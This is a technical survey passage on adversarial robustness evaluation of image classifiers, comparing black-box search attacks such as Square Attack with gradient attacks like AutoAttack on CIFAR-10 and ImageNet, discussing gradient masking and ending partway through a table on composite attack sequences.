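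The total size of the change differs too. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, moving all 3,072 of them by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.7. Changing 24 pixels from black to white gives 8.5, nearly five times as much. Standard adversarial training uses many small changes, so it doesn't prepare a network for a few extreme ones. Networks trained on sparse perturbations resist sparse attacks better.

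The two measures differ widely on ImageNet. SA-MOO flipped 99.2% of the correct answers of networks from the same 2020 release as the PGD-trained ResNet-50 in the table of reference points. The strongest known attacks at 4/255 flip 45.4% of that ResNet-50's correct answers. Almost none of SA-MOO's perturbations would be allowed at 4/255, because they push colour values to the ends of the range, so the higher figure doesn't show that SA-MOO is a stronger attack or that the robust accuracy measured at 4/255 was wrong.

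A sparse attack can still give an upper bound on robust accuracy, provided that the bound is stated for a given pixel limit. An attack that minimises the number of changed pixels gives a bound for every such limit at once, since its results show the share of images misclassified after changes to at most 5, 10 or 20 pixels. *GreedyPixel* compares attacks limited to 4/255 per pixel in one test and sparse attacks with no limit on the change to each pixel in another.

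## How much accuracy black-box search removes, compared with gradient attacks

Under the standard l∞ budgets, black-box pixel search removes less accuracy from adversarially trained classifiers than gradient attacks do, and the gap is much larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In the widest ImageNet comparison, Djilani and colleagues ran 14 black-box attacks on nine defended networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and compared the results with AutoAttack's.

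### Fourteen black-box attacks on ImageNet

The test used 5,000 validation images, the same ones that RobustBench uses, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Any wrong answer counted as success. The 14 attacks differ in how much they rely on surrogate networks:

- Square Attack and SignFlip are pure searches, with up to 1,000 queries per image. SignFlip is decision-based and alternates between shrinking the perturbation and flipping the signs of some of its entries at random.
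- BASES and TREMBA combine queries with surrogates. BASES runs a gradient attack on ten surrogates at once and uses the target's answers to reweight them, over 20 rounds. TREMBA first trains a generator of perturbations on surrogates. It then searches the generator's small input space with natural evolution strategies, using about 4,000 queries.
- The other ten are transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation from a surrogate's gradients and then try it on the target.

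All the surrogates in this test had ordinary training. The table shows success rates averaged over three random seeds. Square Attack's results varied by only about 0.2 points across seeds.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 50.5% | 43.8% | 42.9% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Square Attack | 20.6% | 16.1% | 15.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% |
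| SignFlip | 4.6% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| TREMBA | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| BASES | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Best transfer attack | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Square Attack was by far the strongest black-box attack on these networks, but its success rate was only 33% to 41% of AutoAttack's. Access to class scores makes a large difference. With the same number of queries, SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label, caused about a quarter as many misclassifications as Square Attack on the three ResNets, and even fewer on the large networks.

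The ResNets had standard adversarial training, while ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L also had extensive pretraining and data augmentation. Size by itself seems to matter less. Square Attack reached 8.9% on the smaller ConvNeXt-B and 8.7% on the smaller Swin-B, almost the same as on their larger versions. AutoAttack did slightly better on the smaller versions than on the larger ones, reaching 28.0% on ConvNeXt-B and 27.1% on Swin-B.

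Djilani and colleagues define success as a changed prediction, but their AutoAttack success rates match the leaderboard only if they are computed over the images that the network originally classified correctly. They report 43.8% for the ResNet-50. On the leaderboard, AutoAttack makes that network misclassify about 45% of the images it originally got right, which is 29% of all images.

Square Attack's rates also appear to be percentages of the correctly classified images. When Yatsura and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 queries on what seems to be the same ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 52.5% to 43.5%. That is a loss of 17% of the correct answers but 9% of all images, and Djilani and colleagues' figure of 20.6% is much closer to 17%. Djilani and colleagues rescaled the schedule of square sizes to fit 1,000 queries, which probably explains why their version did slightly better.

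On this reading, Square Attack lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy from 64% to about 54%, and AutoAttack lowers it to 35%. The Swin-L transformer's accuracy drops from about 79% to 72% under Square Attack and to 60% under AutoAttack.

Djilani and colleagues also report a 79% success rate for Square Attack, but it is unclear for which network. In one passage, they give it as a result at 16/255 with twice as many queries. In their summary of the same experiment, they contrast 79.04% with 16.06%, apparently comparing the undefended and defended ResNet-50 at 4/255.

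Both readings are plausible. Square Attack averaged 652 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 at 4/255, so a 79% success rate within 1,000 queries would be reasonable there. If the figure belongs to 16/255, it must describe the defended network, because Square Attack fooled the undefended one on every image at 12.75/255. The 16.1% at 4/255 is clear, but the 79% is too ambiguous to quote for either network.

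### What surrogates add

Among attacks that use surrogates, the transfer attack LGV succeeded on 90.1% of images against the undefended ResNet-50 at 4/255, TREMBA on 89.6% and BASES on 81.1%. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, none of them reached 4%. The advantage Zheng and colleagues found for surrogates on an undefended ResNet-50 therefore disappears on a defended one, at least when the surrogates have ordinary training.

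An attacker can also use adversarially trained surrogates. Djilani and colleagues replaced the surrogate in the transfer attacks with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2, and used an adversarially trained Swin-B for BASES and TREMBA. The results on three defended targets were:

| Target | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, with a robust surrogate | Best transfer attack, robust surrogate | Square Attack |
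|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.4% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1.2% | 12.0% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Swin-L | 1.3% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 8.7% |

BASES beat Square Attack on the two large networks, using 20 rounds of queries where Square Attack used 1,000 queries. But the test favoured BASES, because its Swin-B surrogate came from the same research group as both targets and had the same kind of training. BASES still reached less than half of AutoAttack's success rate.

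The right surrogate depends on how the target was trained. Against the undefended ResNet-50, adversarially trained surrogates cut the success rate of BASES from 81.1% to 17.9%. Zheng and colleagues also found that perturbations transferred better between networks with the same kind of training, which they attribute to the networks relying on the same image frequencies. The targets in their benchmark include several adversarially trained networks for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

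Resistance to AutoAttack is a good but imperfect guide to resistance against black-box attacks. Across the nine networks, the success rates of AutoAttack and the black-box attacks mostly fell together. The exception was an ensemble that mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. AutoAttack had its lowest success rate on this ensemble (25.5%), but BASES with ordinary surrogates had its highest (4.8%). Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's ordinary network shares weaknesses with the surrogates.

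### Square Attack alone against the full AutoAttack

Square Attack comes much closer to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The next table shows accuracy after 5,000 queries with Square Attack's original schedule on the 16 adversarially trained networks that Yatsura and colleagues attacked. The last column divides the accuracy Square Attack removes by the accuracy AutoAttack removes.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | After Square Attack | After AutoAttack | Share of AutoAttack's loss |
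|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 50.8% | 43.2% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 56.3% | 49.3% | 81% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 81% |
| WideResNet-28-10, most robust of the 16 | 89.5% | 67.5% | 62.8% | 82% |
| WideResNet-34-10, smallest gap | 83.5% | 57.3% | 53.3% | 87% |
| WideResNet-28-4, largest gap | 84.4% | 54.9% | 41.4% | 69% |
| Average of all 16 | 86.1% | 58.6% | 52.2% | 81% |

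Square Attack removed an average of 27.6 points of accuracy and AutoAttack 33.9. For 15 of the 16 networks, Square Attack's reduction was between 81% and 87% of AutoAttack's. The gaps for individual networks in the table are less certain than they look, because the Square Attack figures come from 1,000 test images and the AutoAttack figures from all 10,000. With 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Averaging across networks doesn't remove this error, because Yatsura and colleagues used the same images for every network.

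The search does much worse when the budget limits the perturbation's total (l2) size. Croce and Hein tested Square Attack on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with an l2 limit of 0.5 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack. Across five networks trained for that limit, average accuracy fell from 89.5% on clean images to 79.6% under Square Attack and 68.5% under AutoAttack, so Square Attack removed 47% as much accuracy as AutoAttack.

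An l2 search must decide how to distribute the perturbation over the image as well as choose its signs, while an l∞ search chooses only the signs. The schedule of changes also matters more under the l2 limit. When Yatsura and colleagues replaced the manual schedules with learned ones, accuracy after 5,000 queries fell by a further 1.3 to 2.1 points on the five networks, compared with an average of 0.4 points under the l∞ limit.

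All 16 of these CIFAR-10 networks are several years old, and the most robust has 62.8% robust accuracy. The fifth-ranked network on RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, has 70.7%. If Square Attack still removed 81% as much accuracy as AutoAttack, it would take about 16 points from the current top-ranked network, compared with 20 for the strongest known attacks. This extrapolation could be too high, because on ImageNet the ratio of success rates was slightly lower for the strongest networks than for the ResNets.

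### Would more queries close the gap?

A gap between random search and gradient attacks at 1,000 queries may exist only because the search stopped too early. Random search improves gradually, while a gradient attack usually makes most of its progress in the first few dozen steps. Djilani and colleagues gave Square Attack a fifth of the queries it gets in AutoAttack, so their comparison understates how much accuracy the attack can remove.

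Yatsura and colleagues' results show how the gap changes as the budget grows. The table gives the accuracy Square Attack removed in percentage points and, in brackets, as a share of the accuracy AutoAttack removed. The CIFAR-10 column again averages the 16 networks. The two ImageNet networks are adversarially trained ResNets, attacked at 4/255 with AutoAttack's schedule, which worked better on them.

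| Queries | CIFAR-10, 16 networks | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.1 (36%) | 7.3 (27%) | 8.8 (25%) |
| 1,000 | 17.6 (52%) | 9.0 (33%) | 10.6 (30%) |
| 2,500 | 24.2 (71%) | 11.5 (42%) | 13.1 (37%) |
| 5,000 | 27.6 (81%) | 13.5 (49%) | 15.3 (43%) |
| AutoAttack | 33.9 | 27.5 | 35.8 |

The objection is largely right for CIFAR-10. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries closed more than 60% of the remaining gap with AutoAttack, and the last doubling still removed 3.4 points of accuracy. At that rate, two more doublings would match AutoAttack. The gains probably slow down, but with 20,000 queries the parsimonious attack came within two percentage points of the best known success rate on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

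On ImageNet the gap closes much more slowly. The last doubling of queries removed 2.0 points of accuracy from the ResNet-18 and 2.2 from the ResNet-50, leaving gaps of 14 and 20.5 points to AutoAttack. Even if every further doubling gained as much, matching AutoAttack would take about 640,000 queries per image on the ResNet-18 and about three million on the ResNet-50. These estimates are rough because the standard errors exceed one point, but an attacker with a few thousand queries still can't expect to approach AutoAttack. Learned schedules help a little, raising the share of AutoAttack's accuracy loss achieved at 5,000 queries to 53% on the ResNet-18 and 49% on the ResNet-50.

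ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many colour values as CIFAR-10 pictures, so the attacker has far more signs to get right. This is a likely reason for the slower progress, but the networks and budgets also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of image size.

Djilani and colleagues also tested larger query budgets, but their detailed results cover TREMBA and BASES, not Square Attack. At 4/255, quadrupling the queries raised TREMBA's success rate on the defended ResNet-50 from 3.6% to 5.2%. For BASES, they quadrupled the gradient steps on the surrogates instead of the queries, and the success rate stayed below 3%. At 16/255, doubling the query budget raised the success rate from 32.7% to 37.8% for TREMBA and from 13.8% to 14.1% for BASES. They call the effect of more queries negligible, which fits BASES but understates the effect on TREMBA.

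A larger perturbation budget made more difference than extra queries:

| Attack and target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 9.5% | 32.7% |
| BASES, ResNet-50 | 2.8% | 5.1% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA, Swin-L | 1.3% | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| BASES, Swin-L | 1.3% | 2.2% | 4.8% |

Gradient attacks also become stronger as ε grows, so higher black-box success at 16/255 doesn't mean that the gap between the two kinds of attack has narrowed. For comparison, TREMBA succeeded on 99.8% of images against the undefended ResNet-50 at that ε.

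Gradient attacks still remove much more accuracy than black-box search when the two are compared by computation instead of queries. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so 1,000 queries take about as much as 330 steps of PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network that Moon and colleagues attacked, PGD flipped 47.2% of the correctly classified images in 20 steps. Square Attack's CIFAR-10 average in the table above is equivalent to flipping about 20% of correctly classified images with 1,000 queries, though on different networks.

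### Why adversarial training slows the search

Part of the explanation is that fewer images have a successful perturbation to find. Of every 100 images that the defended ImageNet ResNet-50 classifies correctly, AutoAttack flips about 44 and Square Attack 16. Square Attack therefore misses 28 that AutoAttack flips. The remaining 56 survive both attacks, and many of them may have no successful perturbation within the budget. On Swin-L, Square Attack misses 17 images in 100 that AutoAttack flips, and 74 survive both. On both models, most of Square Attack's failures are on images that the gradient attacks couldn't flip either.

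Its misses on vulnerable images need a different explanation. One starts from the training objective. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, the inner maximisation of adversarial training has a simple solution:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Training that makes the left side small must also keep the gradient small, so each change to the image has less effect on the loss.

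A small gradient alone wouldn't slow Square Attack, which only checks whether the margin has fallen. Dividing all the class scores by ten would shrink every gradient tenfold and leave each accept-or-reject decision unchanged. What matters is the gradient's size relative to the margin. Let m be how far the correct class leads. The attacker then has to achieve the following share of the best possible linear change:

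required share = m / (ε‖∇ₓm‖₁)

The share is tiny on a typical undefended network, so a crude perturbation is enough, but it is much larger on an adversarially trained one. If it exceeds 1, no perturbation succeeds under the linear approximation.

In the 4 × 4 toy image from the explanation of Square Attack, the number of successful perturbations falls quickly as the required share rises. The image's clean margin is 1.5 and the best possible change is 2.6, so the required share is 58%. Each of the 16 pixels can move up or down by 8, which gives 65,536 possible perturbations. The table shows how many of them fool the network if the margin grows while the effects of the pixels stay the same.

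| Clean margin | Required share | Successful patterns | Average number of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 998 | 66 |
| 2.1 | 81% | 43 | 1,524 |
| 2.5 | 96% | 1 | 65,536 |

If the margin is 40% larger, or equivalently the gradient is 29% smaller, only 43 of the 998 successful patterns still succeed. A single FGSM step still succeeds in all three cases. Square Attack slows down less than random guessing would because it improves its pattern step by step, but it also has to get more of the signs right to make the network give a wrong answer.

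This argument follows from the linear approximation, and the comparisons in this section didn't measure the required share on real networks. Zheng and colleagues measured something close to it and found that images far from the network's decision boundary, where its answer changes, needed more queries across the attacks they tested. Adversarial training is meant to push that boundary away from the images, so greater distance is the best-supported explanation for the slower search.

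There is less evidence that adversarial training leaves fewer useful random directions. Coarse tiles worked poorly on Meunier and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which fits the idea but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would count how often a random proposal lowers the margin on networks that differ only in whether they were adversarially trained.

The effect of a smoother loss is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues visualised decision boundaries and found that they were smoother on ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, which resist query attacks well, than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which resist them poorly. A fragmented boundary may leave small misclassified regions close to an image, which a random search can find by chance. But the networks also differ in architecture, so the visualisations don't establish that smoothness causes the resistance. A smooth loss should also help a random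 search in other respects, because the effects of separate squares then add up more predictably.

Djilani and colleagues offer several explanations, most of them untested. They propose that adversarial training smooths the loss and so disrupts transfer attacks, and that heavy data augmentation fills regions of image space that some attacks exploit. They also suggest that the strongest defences resist Square Attack because their decision boundaries are unlike the surrogate's, which can't be the reason because Square Attack doesn't use a surrogate.

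On 1,000 ImageNet images, the gradients of adversarially trained targets were closer in direction to those of adversarially trained surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. This similarity explains why BASES improved so much with an adversarially trained surrogate, but it is irrelevant to a search that never computes a gradient.

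## Where search without gradients beats gradient attacks

Gradient attacks usually remove more accuracy than black-box search, but on some defended networks black-box search removes more. The usual cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist within the budget but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on gradient masking. By adapting gradient attacks to each defence, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

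### How a gradient can lead the wrong way

In this example, an image has a single pixel, which the attacker may raise or lower by up to 8. The table shows the network's margin, which is the correct class's lead over the other classes, for different changes to the pixel.

| Change | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +6 | +7 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.26 | −0.54 |

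Around the original image, the margin slopes down to the left by only 0.01 per unit. A gradient attack therefore moves left and fails, stopping at −8 with a margin of 0.92. A change of +8 would have fooled the network, and a search that compares the two ends of the budget finds it in two queries.

Random starts help PGD a little. It succeeds if the pixel starts above +6, which happens one time in eight, so at least one of ten starts succeeds about 74% of the time. If five pixels all had to start in the right range, only one start in about 33,000 would work. A search that flips pixels between −8 and +8 could still correct them one at a time if each correct flip lowers the margin.

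Real defences mask gradients in several ways, and most have a known repair:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated loss | The network is so confident that cross-entropy is almost flat | Use a margin loss on the class scores |
| Non-differentiable step, such as rounding or JPEG compression | The gradient is zero or doesn't exist | Keep the step in the forward pass, but use a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass |
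| Randomness, such as random resizing | Each gradient fits only one random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Very long computation, such as an optimisation loop before classification | The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous | Search over different variables that avoid the loop |
| Jagged loss surface | The gradient leads to a nearby dead end | Take larger steps and restart many times |

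*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example of a saturated loss in networks that read paper ballots. Its tests included a perturbation limit of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. On a ResNet-20, the attacks that took repeated gradient steps on cross-entropy didn't reduce accuracy to zero, and one momentum variant of PGD left it at 16%.

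### The diagnostic rule

An attacker with full access to a network can also query it, so the best white-box attack can't be weaker than the best black-box attack. If a black-box search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, the gradient evaluation was faulty and overstated robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks beating white-box ones among the warning signs of gradient masking. Two others are a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

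*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) measures this problem by a network's obscurity to an attack, defined as the network's loss under the worst possible perturbation minus its loss under that attack. If a stronger attack produces a higher loss, the obscurity is at least the difference between the two attacks' losses.

Their stronger attack was SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates a slope from queries. It draws a random pattern v of +1s and −1s, queries the network on both sides of the current image and calculates

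g = v · ( f(x + cv) − f(x − cv) ) / 2c

where f is the margin and c is the width of the probe. The attack averages g over many patterns and then takes a step, much as PGD does. In the one-pixel example, a probe of width 1 gives a slope of 0.01 and sends the attack left, like the true gradient. A probe of width 8 gives −0.09 and sends it right.

SPSA broke two defences that had looked robust. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, and this long optimisation makes gradients vanish. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75% against the strongest attack its designers tried, but SPSA cut this to 10%. On ImageNet at 2/255, SPSA lowered the accuracy of a network protected by JPEG compression from 15% to 0%.

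On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the gradient-based PGD attack was stronger than the gradient-free SPSA attack, as is usual. PGD reduced accuracy to 47% and SPSA to 51%, and only 0.2% of the images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD.

Comparing attacks image by image matters because averages can hide gradient masking. Suppose PGD fools a network on 50 of 100 images and random search fools it on 45. The averages look normal, but if PGD failed on ten of those 45, then 60 images are vulnerable and the true robust accuracy is at most 40%, not 50%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore advises checking that gradient-free attacks do worse than gradient attacks both on average and image by image, with very few exceptions. It recommends trying at least one gradient-free attack and one attack that uses only the predicted class.

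AutoAttack does the image-by-image check automatically because it runs Square Attack last. Croce and colleagues added a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images in 10,000. Some tolerance makes sense because two imperfect attacks will each succeed on a few images where the other fails.

The warning came from their experience with a defence by Xiao and colleagues, originally claimed to have 52.4% robust accuracy. Square Attack lowered accuracy to 18.50%, over ten points further than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. Running it 30 times instead of once lowered accuracy to 7.40%. This was the only model on the leaderboard with a warning when Croce and colleagues published their guide.

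Researchers now often report a comparison of gradient-free and gradient attacks as evidence for a new defence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 under each attack in AutoAttack. Square Attack was the weakest, as expected when the gradients are usable.

### Adversarially trained MNIST networks

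Search without gradients can also beat gradient attacks on adversarially trained networks, and the best evidence comes from MNIST. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked two networks that had been public targets for years, so other researchers had tried many white-box attacks on them. One came from the team of Aleksander Mądry, who introduced PGD-based training, and the other was trained with TRADES, a later variant of adversarial training. The perturbation budget was 0.3, as in Roith and colleagues' MNIST test. They allowed Square Attack 50 runs with different random starts and 20,000 queries per run, or up to a million queries per image.

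Square Attack left the first network with 88.25% robust accuracy, slightly above the 88.13% left by the best earlier attack. On the TRADES network, using only class scores, it left 92.58%, below the previous record of 93.33%. That difference, about 75 images in 10,000, is small but well above AutoAttack's 0.2-point threshold. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report that Square Attack beat AutoAttack's white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models in that evaluation.

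In single runs on 1,000 images, successful attacks on the first network averaged 299 queries, with a median of 52. Most of the million queries therefore went to images whose predicted label never changed.

The reversal was much larger when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the first network, which had been trained with an l∞ limit, using perturbations limited in total (l2) size instead. The table shows robust accuracy. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries, and Square Attack ran only once.

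| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, the network's robust accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 starts but only 2.4% under Square Attack. Each tenfold increase in starts lowered PGD's result by 15 to 18 percentage points. At that rate, PGD would need more than 10,000 starts to match Square Attack.

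The results for the other black-box attacks show that avoiding gradients was not enough by itself. SignHunter, which searches for the sign of each pixel's change, hardly reduced accuracy. It changes every pixel by the same amount, ε/√d for an image with d pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at ε = 2.5 each one changes by only 0.09, and the network had been trained on changes of up to 0.3. Square Attack's l2 version concentrates the perturbation in a few places, where it can exceed 0.3.

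### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar class scores to pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Neither needs adversarial examples during training, so both take much less compute than adversarial training. Both seemed at first to defend against attacks, but Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, plotted the loss around individual images and found a jagged surface with many local maxima, where PGD gets stuck.

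On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the network trained with logit squeezing kept 70.6% accuracy against PGD with its default 40 steps. Using 200 larger steps reduced this to 39.0%, and repeating that attack from 10,000 random starts reduced it to 5.0%. The same changes to the attack reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran Square Attack on the same networks, once per image, with up to 20,000 queries. The table shows robust accuracy. The restarts column gives results for 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, where the perturbation budget was 16/255.

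| Network | PGD, default | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

Square Attack reduced accuracy the most on only one of the four networks. Its main advantage on MNIST was that it needed less computation. It used at most 20,000 queries per image, while PGD with 10,000 starts can take two million gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, the well-tuned PGD was the stronger attack and took up to 40,000 steps.

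SPSA did much worse than Square Attack on the two MNIST networks. It used more than 1.6 million queries per image and still left 44.8% accuracy with clean logit pairing and 54.1% with logit squeezing. A likely reason for the gap is that SPSA estimates a slope and follows it, so a jagged loss surface can trap it just as it traps PGD. Square Attack compares margins before and after a large jump, so the slope in between doesn't affect it.

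### Defences exposed more recently

Andriushchenko and colleagues also used Square Attack on a defence called post-averaging, which averages a network's outputs over random points around the image. At 8/255, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 15.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, where PGD had left 88.4% and 76.1%. They note that GenAttack, the genetic algorithm, had also reduced the robust accuracy of defences based on randomness or on rounding the input.

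*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) found that classifiers trained by reinforcement learning resisted PGD substantially better than those trained by ordinary supervised learning. Under Square Attack the advantage disappeared, with 11.96% accuracy for reinforcement learning and 11.6% for supervised learning. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from disrupting the gradients that PGD uses.

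The result changed when both training methods were combined with adversarial examples, with reinforcement learning keeping 32.41% accuracy under Square Attack and supervised learning 19.55%. The paper suggests that a flatter loss makes the search less efficient. If so, more queries might remove part of the 13-point lead.

*Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, performed well against attacks that used gradients computed through the compression, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under attacks that replaced the compression with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The black-box attack appears to have been PGD on a substitute model, so the result confirms gradient masking but doesn't show how effective random search would be.

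### Defences that mislead the search

Randomness in a defence can defeat both gradient attacks and black-box search. Square Attack keeps a new square only if the measured margin is the lowest so far. Suppose the true margin is 1.0 and the defence adds random noise of up to 0.2 to each reading. A square that raises the true margin to 1.1 may produce a reading of 0.9, so the attack keeps it. If the next square lowers the true margin to 0.95 but produces a reading of 1.05, the attack rejects it. Averaging repeated queries reduces the noise, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of queries. Cutting the noise tenfold takes 100 queries per proposal, which turns a 5,000-query attack into one of 500,000.

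Carlini and colleagues said randomised models were the type that most often defeated the gradient-free attacks of 2019. Post-averaging was an exception, perhaps because averaging removes much of the noise. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised models from RobustBench partly because they can classify the same image differently on different runs, which changes what robust accuracy means. An attacker who queries such a model often enough may also get a wrong answer by luck.

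A defence can also alter the scores without randomness, for example by rounding them coarsely. This hides most small improvements in the margin, so the search rejects them. Carlini and colleagues recommend decision-based attacks here, because a defence is less likely to block them by accident. One such attack, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the edge of the wrong class towards the original. It often finds perturbations about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.

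Some defences are designed to stop query attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) shapes the gradient information that an attacker can infer from the scores, without adding randomness. The method lowered the success rates of four attacks on two datasets, including attacks adapted to it, without reducing clean accuracy, but it makes classification about 15% slower. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) also targets score-based attackers who adapt to the defence. Older approaches add a little noise to each input or look for series of suspiciously similar queries.

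These defences may be useful for a service that hides its model, but they complicate the diagnostic rule. They can make Square Attack fail even though adversarial examples still exist, so a low success rate for the search becomes weak evidence of robust accuracy. An evaluator would need to attack the network with full access, using a method that bypasses the defence.

### Why agreement is not proof

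A gradient attack passes the test if it beats a black-box search, but passing means little if the search was weak. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used SPSA to check a range of kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and some small neural networks. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model except the Laplace RFC, where it revealed gradient masking. However, for most models it averaged only 16 random patterns per step. Mosbach and colleagues used a batch of 8,192 on MNIST and still missed most of the adversarial examples on the networks with logit squeezing. The detection of masking on the Laplace RFC is therefore much stronger evidence than the failure to detect it on the other models.

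Both kinds of attack can also fail on the same images. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tested a network with 86.81% clean accuracy. Square Attack lowered accuracy to 81.81%, and a version of AutoAttack for randomised models lowered it to 76.63%. AutoAttack is expected to lower accuracy more than Square Attack when a network has usable gradients. But perturbations computed on other networks lowered accuracy even further than AutoAttack did. The paper therefore doesn't present 76.63% as the worst case, and suggests that stronger attacks designed for this defence may reduce it further.

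## Searching for the best sequence of gradient attacks

An evaluator with full access to a network can run several gradient attacks and count an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. Sequence search uses an optimiser to choose the attacks, the loss and step count for each, and their order. It still needs white-box access because nearly all the attacks use gradients.

### Composite attacks and automatic adaptation

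*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (CAA; Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) chains attacks so that each starts from the image the previous one produced. CAA clips the accumulated perturbation whenever it exceeds ε. The reasoning is that an early attack can bring the image close to the decision boundary, and a later attack with a different loss can push it across. CAA also keeps the image from every stage, so an early success still counts if a later attack undoes it.

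For the l∞ limit, CAA chooses from five gradient attacks, SPSA and an empty step that does nothing. Each attack can have eight magnitudes and eight step counts, which gives 448 options per position and about 90 million sequences of three attacks. The search minimises

score = −(number of misclassified images) + α · (total number of steps)

with α = 0.001. One more misclassified image therefore outweighs almost 1,000 extra steps, and the cost term does little more than break ties. NSGA-II ran the search, starting with 20 sequences and adding ten in each of 40 generations, or about 420 in all. Because a single score puts all candidates in one order, this set-up makes little use of NSGA-II's ability to keep a range of trade-offs.

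For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, CAA selected 50 steps of a multi-targeted attack, then 25 more steps of the same attack, then 125 steps of PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Each multi-targeted step covers nine wrong classes, so the sequence takes 800 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 4,850 for AutoAttack. The table shows robust accuracy, first with this sequence reused on other networks and then with a new search for each network. The ImageNet row also reuses a sequence.

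| Network | AutoAttack | Reused sequence | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 49.25% | 49.18% | 49.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 51.28% | 51.19% | 51.10% |
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images | 59.53% | 59.45% | 59.38% |
| CIFAR-10, margin-maximising training | 41.44% | 40.87% | 40.69% |
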